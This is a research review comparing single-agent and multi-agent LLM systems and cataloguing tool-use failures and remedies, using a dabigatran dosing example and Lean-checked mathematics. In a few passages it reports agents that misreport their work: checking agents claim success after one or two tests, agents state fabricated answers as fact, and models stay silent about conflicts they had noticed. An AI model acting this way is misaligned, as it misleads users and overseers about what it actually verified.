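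| Gemini 2.5 Pro, FRAMES | 60.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MuSiQue | 39.1 | 39.1 | 43.5 |
| Average | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |

In all four comparisons that used the two open-weight models, the single model did best. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, the debate did better on both sets of questions. With a limit of only 100 tokens, teams did better on average, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because neither approach produced useful reasoning with so few tokens.

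They conclude that, above the smallest budget, the single model was always either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. They count two systems as indistinguishable if their 95% confidence intervals overlap, which is a lenient test because a difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap a little. "Matches teams while using fewer tokens" describes the results better than the "outperform" in the paper's title.

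The Gemini results may overstate the value of teams because the researchers could request a thinking budget but not enforce it. A single call's visible reasoning levelled off well below the requested amount, while several calls under the same nominal limit produced more in total. The researchers therefore tried a longer prompt that told the single model to consider different interpretations of the question before answering. With a 500-token thinking budget, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 39.1% to 42.3% on MuSiQue but lowered it from 60.0% to 45.0% on FRAMES.

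### Small models working together

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its conference abstract reports that teams of small models "consistently outperform" much larger single models on tasks that require tools, but the full paper gives more mixed results.

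The team has an orchestrator and three subagents, one each for searching the web, running Python code and reading files. The subagents never communicate with each other. They and the orchestrator write their main results to a structured memory, which only the orchestrator reads. In the single-agent version, one model calls all the tools and rereads the whole history at every step.

The researchers used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8 billion (8B) or 32 billion (32B) parameters. In the results below, the single agents and the team's orchestrator could reason at length before acting.

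| Benchmark | Questions | 8B single agent (%) | 8B team (%) | 32B single agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | 165 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| MuSiQue (linked facts, with web search) | 200 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 200 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

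The small team beat the larger single agent only on AIME, by six questions out of 60, and tied with it on GAIA. This is impressive for a model a quarter of the size, but the team didn't consistently outperform the larger agent.

The two 8B columns are more relevant to the value of teamwork, because both use the same model and tools. The team's large gains were on GPQA and AIME, where it hardly used its subagents. With reasoning switched on, the orchestrator made no tool calls on AIME and only five across the 198 GPQA questions. It used its subagents heavily on GAIA and MuSiQue, where the team gained about one percentage point, or two questions, on each benchmark.

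The large gains therefore can't come from several agents working together. They seem to come from prompting the orchestrator to analyse the question first, then giving it that analysis from the structured memory when it answers. Removing the memory lowered the AIME score from 55.0% to 36.7%, below the single agent's 40.0%. Removing the coding subagent raised the score to 60.0%. A single agent could use the same kind of memory, but the researchers didn't test this.

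Extra computation doesn't explain the gains either. The single 8B agent processed about 19,500 tokens per question with reasoning switched on, while the team used between 9,100 and 11,700, depending on which of its agents reasoned. Each subagent returned a short result, so the orchestrator didn't have to reread every web page and tool output. In Anthropic's experience, by contrast, teams use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single agents. The difference shows how much token use depends on what agents pass back.

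The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Tran and Kiela had teams share a fixed amount of reasoning on questions without tools, where messages could only lose information. Żywot and colleagues let the systems use different amounts of computation and gave them tools that could return thousands of irrelevant words. Their models were also weak by 2026 standards, and a better model might keep track of a long history without help.

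The studies also disagree about where to put the better model. In Żywot and colleagues' system, larger subagents barely helped: an 8B orchestrator that reasoned at length scored 23.0% on GAIA with 1.7B subagents and 23.6% with 32B ones. Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams did better on BrowseComp-Plus when the stronger model was used for the subagents. Their team scored 37% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 directing copies of the weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 42% with the roles swapped. The gaps for OpenAI and Google models were in the same direction and also small, between two and five points.

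The difference may come from how much work the subagents do. In the Qwen system, each subagent handles one short request and returns, while in the scaling study each takes several steps of its own in every round. A weak model can run a search that another model has planned, but may struggle to decide what to search for next.

### What developers recommend

Professional agent developers mostly recommend starting with one agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then found that a better prompt for a single agent worked equally well. It recommends several agents when irrelevant material would crowd the context, when parts of the work can run in parallel, or when an agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions.

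Anthropic also advises dividing work according to the information each part needs. Developers often give agents the roles found in a software company, so that one writes a feature, another tests it and a third reviews it. The tester then lacks the first agent's reasons for its choices, so the agents have to keep sending each other explanations. In one of Anthropic's experiments with such roles, agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Under this advice, one agent would handle the clearance, dose band and interaction check in the dosing problem, because all three depend on the same facts about the patient.

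Searches of separate sources are easier to divide among agents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a programmer who is adding a feature to a large project and needs to find an existing function for formatting dates. A subagent can find it without the project's full history and without filling the main agent's context with files. A hospital could similarly use a subagent to find every creatinine measurement in twenty years of notes, provided the subagent returns each value with its date.

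Anthropic also recommends using a separate agent to check finished work, since it can run tests without knowing how another agent wrote the code. Checking agents sometimes run only one or two tests and then report success, so their instructions need to tell them to run every test.

There are fewer reasons to use multiple agents now that single agents can load information when they need it. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), published on 22 October, discusses when to fold subagents back into the main agent's loop. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends a single agent that can search for tools and load "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular jobs. In Anthropic's work with customers, this often did better than either a team of subagents or one enormous prompt, and was usually cheaper and faster. One customer found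 it roughly twice as fast as its previous multi-agent system.

Some of the problems in that account come from how companies organise their staff. Different departments build overlapping subagents, add conflicting rules to shared instructions, and test their own part without anyone measuring the final result. Using a single agent doesn't automatically mean that someone will measure it. The customers are unnamed, so the account is useful as practical experience but can't show how often the change would help.

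OpenHands, a framework for building software-development agents, has moved somewhat towards single agents. Neubig argued for them in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, when multi-agent frameworks were becoming popular. Soni, Li and colleagues (2026) built on the idea in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, using one agent with a few general tools, including code execution, web search, a browser and a file viewer. They argue that agents with specialised tools or designs often fail at tasks their developers didn't plan for.

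More recently, OpenHands has recommended that when a single agent stalls on a long task, developers try CAID, its method for software agents that work asynchronously, before giving the single agent a larger budget. The two positions are compatible, since a developer can start with one agent and add others only when it gets stuck. But the newer advice conflicts with the idea that a single agent given the same computation will usually do as well as a team. A long software project may be an exception because its files hold much of the shared information, so agents can read the current code instead of relying on each other's summaries.

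## How do tool-using systems fail, and what reduces the failures?

The system goes through the same stages to work out the 70-year-old man's dose of dabigatran whether it uses one agent or several. It plans the steps, chooses its tools, sends them inputs, reads their outputs and writes an answer. An error at any stage can lead to the wrong dose, and a check that catches one kind of error may miss another.

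| Stage | What can go wrong | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The plan has no interaction check, so nobody looks up dronedarone | A fixed list of required steps |
| Choice of tool | The model guesses the clearance, or searches the web for a creatinine value that is already in the record | A log of tool calls to compare with the list of steps |
| Input | The model sends the creatinine in the wrong unit | A required unit, or limits on the value |
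| Output | The label database still holds an old dosing table | A revision date on every result |
| Use of the output | The model reads the row for leg clots, or decides that a clearance of 50 can't be right and ignores it | Code that selects the dose from the clearance, diagnosis and medicines |
| Final answer | The answer gives 75 mg but leaves out that the dose depends on dronedarone, so nobody reviews it if he stops taking that drug | A comparison of the answer with the tool results |

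An unnecessary call to a tool or subagent can make the answer worse as well as waste time. Żywot and colleagues describe a case in which the model already had the correct value of an identifier, but its search subagent returned a wrong one, which the coding subagent used to calculate the final answer. In other cases, a search found nothing and the system gave no answer, although the model might have answered correctly without searching. With extended reasoning switched off, the orchestrator often made the opposite mistake of stopping at a plausible guess without checking it.

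Agents also conclude more from a tool's result than it supports. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the times in a set of evidence matched but the locations were impossible. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that checked only the times, then treated the positive result as confirmation of all the evidence. None of the other models tested on the case noticed the impossible locations either.

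An agent's final report can be false in several independent ways. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent reporting that Alice has sent three emails about a deadline. The agent may never have opened the mailbox, the mailbox may have returned a different number of emails, or their subject lines may not mention a deadline. The paper proposes checking such reports against receipts for the tool calls.

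### A correct calculator and a clearance of 0.56

Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre (µmol/L) instead of mg/dL. One mg/dL is 88.4 µmol/L, so the man's 1.4 mg/dL would appear in his record as 124 µmol/L. If the model sends 124 to a calculator that expects mg/dL, the calculator computes

(70 × 72) / (72 × 124) = 0.56 mL/min

The correct answer is 50. The calculator processed its input correctly and showed no error message because the input was a valid number. Running it again would return 0.56, as would a vote among three agents that all used the same input. A model that relied on this result would produce the false conclusion that the man's kidneys had almost stopped working.

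This error is so large that a creatinine limit of, say, 25 mg/dL would reject the call, but smaller errors need other checks.

| Mistake in the call | Clearance returned | Limits on inputs | Required units | Comparison with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 µmol/L sent as mg/dL | 0.56 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Weight of 159 pounds sent as kilograms | 110 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL taken from an old note | 54 | Missed | Missed | Caught |

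The second and third mistakes are more dangerous because they give believable results that would double his dose. Requiring a unit works only if the model copies the unit from the record along with the number. The comparison has to check the value, unit and date against the record, which a second agent can't do if it sees only the first agent's inputs.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) counted the failures in 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems. Expert annotators began with about 150 traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did, and built a list of categories from the failures they found.

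Three annotators then labelled samples independently and revised the definitions where they disagreed. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Labelling the whole collection by hand was too slow, so the team had OpenAI's o1 label the traces, after finding that it agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.77.

| Category | Failure | Share of failures (%) |
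|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating completed steps | 15.7 |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4 |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8 |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8 |
| | Disobeying an assigned role | 1.5 |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting differently from the agent's own reasoning | 13.2 |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4 |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8 |
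| | Restarting the conversation unexpectedly | 2.2 |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 |
| | Withholding information | 0.85 |
| Checking the result (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1 |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2 |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2 |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are proportions of all the failures found, and one run could contain several. They don't show how often each type of failure ruined a run. In one example of poor checking, a team of agents wrote a chess program and confirmed that the code compiled, but didn't test whether it followed the rules of chess.

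Some of the most common failures may do little damage. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the same categories to 310 runs in which an agent diagnosed faults in computer systems. Repeated steps appeared in over 90% of successful runs with one model, Kimi-K2. An engineer might also read the same measurement several times to check whether a repair had worked.

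Incorrect checking separated success from failure much more clearly. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports it in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, the figures were 94% and 50%. Part of each gap comes from the definition, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and then submits it has necessarily checked it badly. The gaps therefore don't show how many failures better checking would have prevented.

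Reporting these percentages to one decimal place overstates how certain the failure labels are. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models given the same runs and definitions could disagree about the detailed cause of a failure. The broad categories are probably more reliable than small differences such as 7.4% versus 6.8%.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix ChatDev, a system in which agents act as the staff of a software company. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and changes that included checking the program against the user's overall goal raised it by 15.6. Most of their runs used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the shares and the gains may differ with current models.

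### Trusting a faulty tool

These categories don't separate failures that begin in a tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied those failures by giving 14 models working tools and altering the results. In web search, the researchers replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as the name of Germany's previous chancellor. They added a false claim to a subagent's document summaries. For a code tool, they multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor of up to two, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

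| Tool | Correct without the tool (%) | Used the false result (%) | Used it on questions the model could answer alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Subagent's summaries | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Relying on a search result rather than memory is often sensible for recent facts, but the models also gave up correct answers to questions whose answers never change. All 14 initially named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey that reached space earlier but never orbited.

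Models differed most with the code tool. Muse Glimmer accepted 4.9% of the altered numbers and GPT-5.4 nano accepted 60.4%, although both could do about 93% of the calculations without help. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, took only the search test, and each used the false result about half the time.

The models sometimes detected the problem without warning the user. Two Qwen models wrote out their full reasoning, which mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the cases where they accepted an altered number. In about two-thirds or more of these cases, the reasoning also contained the correct value. Yet across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that used a false result from search or code included a warning.

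A corrupted tool can leave an agent worse off than no tool at all. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, ran the same agents with sound results, misleading results, or no useful results. Keeping the prompt and the loop unchanged meant that only the information differed. From the scores, one can also work out how often a tool may mislead an agent before the agent would do better without it:

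(sound − none) / (sound − misleading)

| Task and model | Sound results | No results | Misleading results | Break-even share of misleading cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| School mathematics with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

The HotpotQA scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. GPT-4o does better than Qwen2.5-7B without the tool, so it takes fewer misleading cases to cancel out the tool's benefit. As models improve, a tool therefore has to be more reliable to remain worth using.

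These break-even shares assume that a faulty tool gives the agent misleading results throughout the task. When Qwen2.5-7B received a misleading result early but could find correct ones later, it still scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, far above its score without any tool results. Few working databases are wrong often enough to reach the shares in the table. But a consistent error about one drug could harm every patient who takes it, even if the database is accurate on average.

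It is less clear whether stronger models rely on tools more appropriately. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally accepted fewer false results, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that could consult a small network trained to classify linked items. The agents adopted almost all of the network's output, and stronger models adopted more of it, even when they could have found a better answer themselves. A model can check a sum by redoing it but has no similarly simple way to check a trained predictor's output.

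### Ignoring a sound tool and reasoning less with code

Making a model more suspicious of tool results can cause it to reject good ones. Yang and colleagues told six models to compare tool results with what they already knew. When search results were false, the models used the wrong answer 67.6% of the time, down from 75.4%. But their accuracy with sound results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%, and their accuracy with the subagent's summaries fell from 68.1% to 63.7%.

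This instruction is not worth using with most search tools. It lowers accuracy by 3.3 points when the results are sound and prevents 7.8 points of errors when they are false. Even if every prevented error became a correct answer, it would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of searches returned false results.

Using a code tool may also make a model rely less on its own reasoning. The same six models accepted 40.2% of the altered numbers when their code tool returned them, but 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The models could do most of these sums themselves, so they seem to have stopped relying on their own answers once they had run code. The source of the number may not be the only reason for the gap, because the two conditions also differed in whether a tool was available and how the exchange was formatted.

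When the code tool returned correct results, the models got 99.8% of the sums right, so the tool was very useful for arithmetic. A code tool is more likely to do harm when the calculation is the easy part, as in the exam questions where ChemToolAgent made mostly reasoning errors. In DELEGATE-52, four models also damaged documents more when they had file and code tools. Neither result isolates the effect of code, because the models had other tools.

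### Stating when a tool applies

Developers can prevent some errors by giving the model better information about its tools. A standard description covers how to call a tool, but often not when to call it. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) adds a contract with the tool's preconditions (what the system must already have), its effects (what the tool makes available) and a risk label.

In the dosing case, the contract for the dose lookup would require a clearance, a diagnosis and a list of medicines. A program could hide the lookup until the agent had all three, which would keep the agent from choosing a dose too early. The contract would prevent the unit error only if it also specified the unit of the creatinine.

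Four models completed 77.5% of 102 office tasks when they were shown all 100 tools. They completed 98.0% with contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 had inferred, and 99.0% with correct contracts. The contracts also cut token use by about 90%, because the program showed the model only one tool at each step. A simpler filter that chose five tools by keyword lowered success to 62.0%, presumably because it sometimes left out the tool the model needed.

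The tools were invented and their results simulated, so the test left out outages, access problems and incomplete documentation. With documentation alone, Claude Opus 4.8's contracts revealed the right next tool in 84.1% of steps. They did so in every step once the model had also seen records of successful runs. Those records came mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's tasks, which gave the contracts an advantage they wouldn't have on a new kind of task.

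Rewriting a tool's ordinary description is a less drastic remedy. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that finds the year a scientific work was published. When asked about Newton's law of gravitation, an agent entered the name of the law. A better description, which specified the work's full title as the input, led the agent to enter *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*.

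The researchers trained a model to write such descriptions and tested them on thousands of real web services that it hadn't seen in training. On requests that needed several steps, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 33.5% to 44.6%. Prompting a model to rewrite the descriptions using general guidelines, without the special training, achieved most of that gain, raising the rate to 41.5%. On single-step requests, this simpler method did slightly better than the trained model, with 61.6% against 60.7%.

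These figures may overstate the success rate in use, because the test supplied the correct intermediate result after each step even if the agent had made a mistake. The gains were also much smaller on a different benchmark, where better descriptions raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by at most 1.4 points. For the clearance calculator, a description could state that creatinine must be in mg/dL and that values in µmol/L need dividing by 88.4. This is easy to add, but the model can still overlook it, whereas a program that rejects calls without a unit will catch the omission even if the model ignores the description.

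### Preferring tools that people can inspect

If an error does get through, someone has to find it. *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives every tool a penalty score that rises as the tool gets less dependable or harder to debug. A calculator scores 2, a logistic regression 7, the larger text classifier BERT 20, and a call to a language model 30. Logistic regression is a simple formula that adds up weighted features, so a person can see which features drove a prediction. The model drafts up to four plans and chooses the one with the lowest total score that it predicts will be as accurate as the others.

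The tests paired each of five models with 13 kinds of question about patents and conference papers. With this method, cost was similar or lower in 61 of the 65 combinations, and performance was similar or better in 48. On easy questions, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0.86 to 0.95, while Llama 3.1's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

The data were real, although the questions came from templates. Lower costs mainly show that the models followed the instruction to minimise them. The main reason to want inspectable tools is that people might find errors faster, but the study didn't measure this. Inspection also reveals only what the tool records. A doctor can easily spot the unit error if a clearance calculator logs "creatinine 124 mg/dL", but has to work out what happened if it logs only "0.56".

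### Recovering from faults

Some faults are obvious, such as a database that doesn't respond. Retrying is the simplest remedy, but it won't fix an outdated search result or an input in the wrong format. Babu and Agrawal tested an orchestrator that identifies the type of fault and chooses a matching response, such as refreshing a search or correcting an input. Overall, it completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for retrying and 93.8% for making a new plan. The difference depended on how many recovery attempts the system could make.

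| Recovery attempts allowed | Tasks failed, retry only (%) | Tasks failed, new plan (%) | Tasks failed, matched response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Matching the response to the fault helped about as much as allowing one extra retry. That benefit matters when each attempt is slow or expensive. Retrying can also be dangerous when a tool changes something, because a system that repeats a prescription order after a timeout might place it twice.

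The evidence comes almost entirely from synthetic tasks. The main test used 100 such tasks with artificial faults, and simulated the agent's behaviour instead of running a language model. Babu and Agrawal acknowledge that they wrote both the faults and the recovery rules, so the rules may handle these faults better than they would handle real ones. In a small test with a live model, all three methods completed every task.

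### Independent checks of outputs

Retrying doesn't help when a tool returns a believable wrong answer, because the system gets no error to trigger a retry. In Babu and Agrawal's simulation, systems without a verifier returned such answers in 13% to 18% of completed tasks. Adding a verifier to their orchestrator reduced that rate to zero. With a live model, the verifier raised success from 96.7% to 100%, a difference of one run out of 30.

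In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving real files and databases and introduced faults into 2,100 runs. The agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26% of runs, depending on the agent. Typically, the agent had accepted faulty data the first time it saw them and based its answer on them.

A separate monitor then checked the agents' work against the tools' structured outputs and flagged what they needed to correct. It raised the rate of correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. The faults were still artificial, but the agents were real, so it is more realistic to expect confident wrong answers to fall by about a third than to disappear.

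Asking the same model to check itself takes fewer resources but is less effective. Yang and colleagues told agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, which lowered their use of altered numbers from 40.2% to 30.4% and of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, without reducing accuracy when the results were sound. The effect on search was probably smaller because each question had one fixed wrong answer that further searches were likely to return again. Labelling false search results as unreliable lowered their use to 70.3%, but someone has to know which results to label.

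After rejecting a bad result, the system also needs another source. If the label database is out of date, an agent that falls back on its memory may recall the same old dose. A current copy of the label or a pharmacist would be a better fallback. Sebin and colleagues recommend a similar rule for agents that repair computer systems. The agent may finish only when a tool confirms the repair, for example by showing that an alert has cleared.

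A test with a known answer can expose a broken tool before anyone relies on it. Yang and colleagues' faulty code tool changed every number it returned, so an agent could have found the fault by asking the tool to print 1. A hospital could run its clearance calculator on a test patient each morning. That would catch a calculator that had started returning wrong results, but the hospital would still need to check the units sent for each real patient.

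## Which modules stay useful as general models improve?

A hospital that sets up a clearance calculator, a label search and a checking agent this year will probably run them with a better general model next year. As the model improves, a module has to perform better to be worth keeping. Some modules soon fail to do so, while others become more useful because a better model can operate them properly.

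### The same tools with an older and a newer model

*Open, Reliable, and Collective* (Dang, Dao and Jiang, 2026) compares two small OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini from 2024 and gpt-5-mini from 2025, on the same questions from 15 benchmarks. Each model answered directly, then as a ReAct agent with one of two toolboxes. The first has 13 tools from an earlier project, OctoTools. The second, OpenTools, has 42, including search, calculation, chemistry programs and maze solvers that users contributed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

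| Task group (number of benchmarks) | gpt-4o-mini alone | With 13 tools | With 42 tools | gpt-5-mini alone | With 13 tools | With 42 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and puzzles (4) | 45.4 | 55.5 | 69.0 | 74.4 | 73.1 | 79.9 |
| Mathematics and reasoning (4) | 43.8 | 48.7 | 59.0 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 85.3 |
| Science (3) | 46.5 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 79.9 |
| Medicine (3) | 43.6 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 69.6 | 69.1 | 71.5 |
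| General assistant tasks (1) | 5.5 | 14.2 | 28.5 | 21.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Average of all 15 | 42.2 | 49.3 | 58.2 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 78.1 |

The older model improved in every group. The first toolbox raised the average of the newer model, gpt-5-mini, by less than one point, entirely because of gains on the general assistant tasks. On the other 14 benchmarks, the first toolbox lowered gpt-5-mini's average from 77.2% to 75.8%, while the second raised it to 79.7%.

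On the assistant tasks, which come from the GAIA benchmark and require outside actions such as web searches, the newer gpt-5-mini gained 31 and 35 points with tools, while the older gpt-4o-mini gained 9 and 23. On its own, gpt-5-mini failed almost four in five of these tasks, because longer reasoning can't reveal what is on a page the model has never read. It also got more out of the same tools than gpt-4o-mini did, much as the stronger models did in Crucible.

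In other groups, many of the tools did work that gpt-5-mini could already do. One example is Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four given numbers. The gpt-4o-mini agent solved 76.7% of these puzzles with the first toolbox and 98.7% with the second, but the gpt-5-mini agent solved all of them with either. A specialised tool could still help with harder puzzles. On a set of algorithmic puzzles presented as pictures, the gpt-5-mini agent scored 71.7% with the first toolbox and 85.2% with the second, perhaps partly because of the maze solvers.

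Dang and colleagues attribute the second toolbox's advantage to better tools, but it also has three times as many as the first, so wider coverage may explain just as much of it. They also chose a suitable subset of tools for each benchmark, which is harder to do for unfamiliar requests. With a different agent design, gpt-5-mini averaged 71.1% overall with the first toolbox, less than it scored without tools.

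### How general models overtook a geometry solver

The same change has happened in mathematics over a longer period. Producing a reliable proof involves several tasks, and general models have taken over only some of them.

In January 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which combined a narrow language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts from known ones by fixed rules. Such an engine can't complete a proof that needs a point or line missing from the original figure. For example, one way to prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal is to add the midpoint of the base, which helps divide the figure into two matching triangles. The language model suggested such additions, and the engine derived what followed from them. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while GPT-4 alone solved none.

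Eighteen months later, in July 2025, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems without such an engine, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

General models moved on to research problems in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in May. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), and OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

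General models may be replacing some multi-agent systems too. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent produced almost all of OpenAI's October math results from one prompt. A month earlier, OpenAI had used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computation on the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. But the problems were different, so this doesn't show that one agent could have replaced the 10,000. Leech and colleagues note that one of the most important October results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

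Human guidance also remained important for the best-known result of the year, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites an account of the months Alpöge had spent guiding Anthropic's Claude towards it.

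### Why the proof checker kept its value

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks each step against fixed rules of logic. A general model can write the proof, but the kernel rejects any invalid step, however convincing it sounds.

About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The day after releasing the papers, OpenAI withdrew three that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs.

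The withdrawals are weak statistical evidence that papers with Lean code are sounder. All three resulted from one error, and even if the code made no difference, that error had about a 55% chance of being in a paper without code. A better reason to trust Lean is that its kernel would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign.

However, Lean can't detect when someone has given it the wrong theorem to check. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena shows a plausible Lean version that accidentally allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempted proof. Another misstatement might be provable but not what the author meant. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem.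 The clearance calculator had a similar problem when it received creatinine in the wrong unit.

This problem didn't arise for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of it that experts had carefully checked. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how people tested the 17 million lines of proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two comparison programs confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, which addresses the possibility of a flaw in Lean's logic.

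In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) also used a separately written kernel to check the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results that the theorems depend on, and found no errors. People could hardly have done this by reading, because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page draft dated 22 November, still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses.

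General models have also taken over much of the work of translating proofs into Lean. People took about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to check their own results.

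| Job | Who or what did it before | Who or what did it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the proof | Mathematicians, or a narrow solver for olympiad geometry | General models, sometimes with months of expert guidance |
| Translate it into formal code | Specialists | General models |
| Check each step of the code | A proof checker | A proof checker |
| Confirm that the code states the right theorem | Experts | Experts, where they have had time |

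The last job can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional cases, called the sporadic groups. The project still helped to correct the mathematics. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument and proved the result another way.

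General models can also do some of the checking. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. This finds mistakes quickly, but a model that finds none might have missed one.

### Written procedures loaded on demand

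Anthropic recommends loading skills into a single agent. These are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent sees a short description of each skill and loads the rest when the skill seems relevant. For the 70-year-old man, a skill might set out the dosing steps and include a reminder to check the creatinine's unit. A hospital could edit these instructions in minutes and use them with a new model, whereas it would have to redo fine-tuning from the start.

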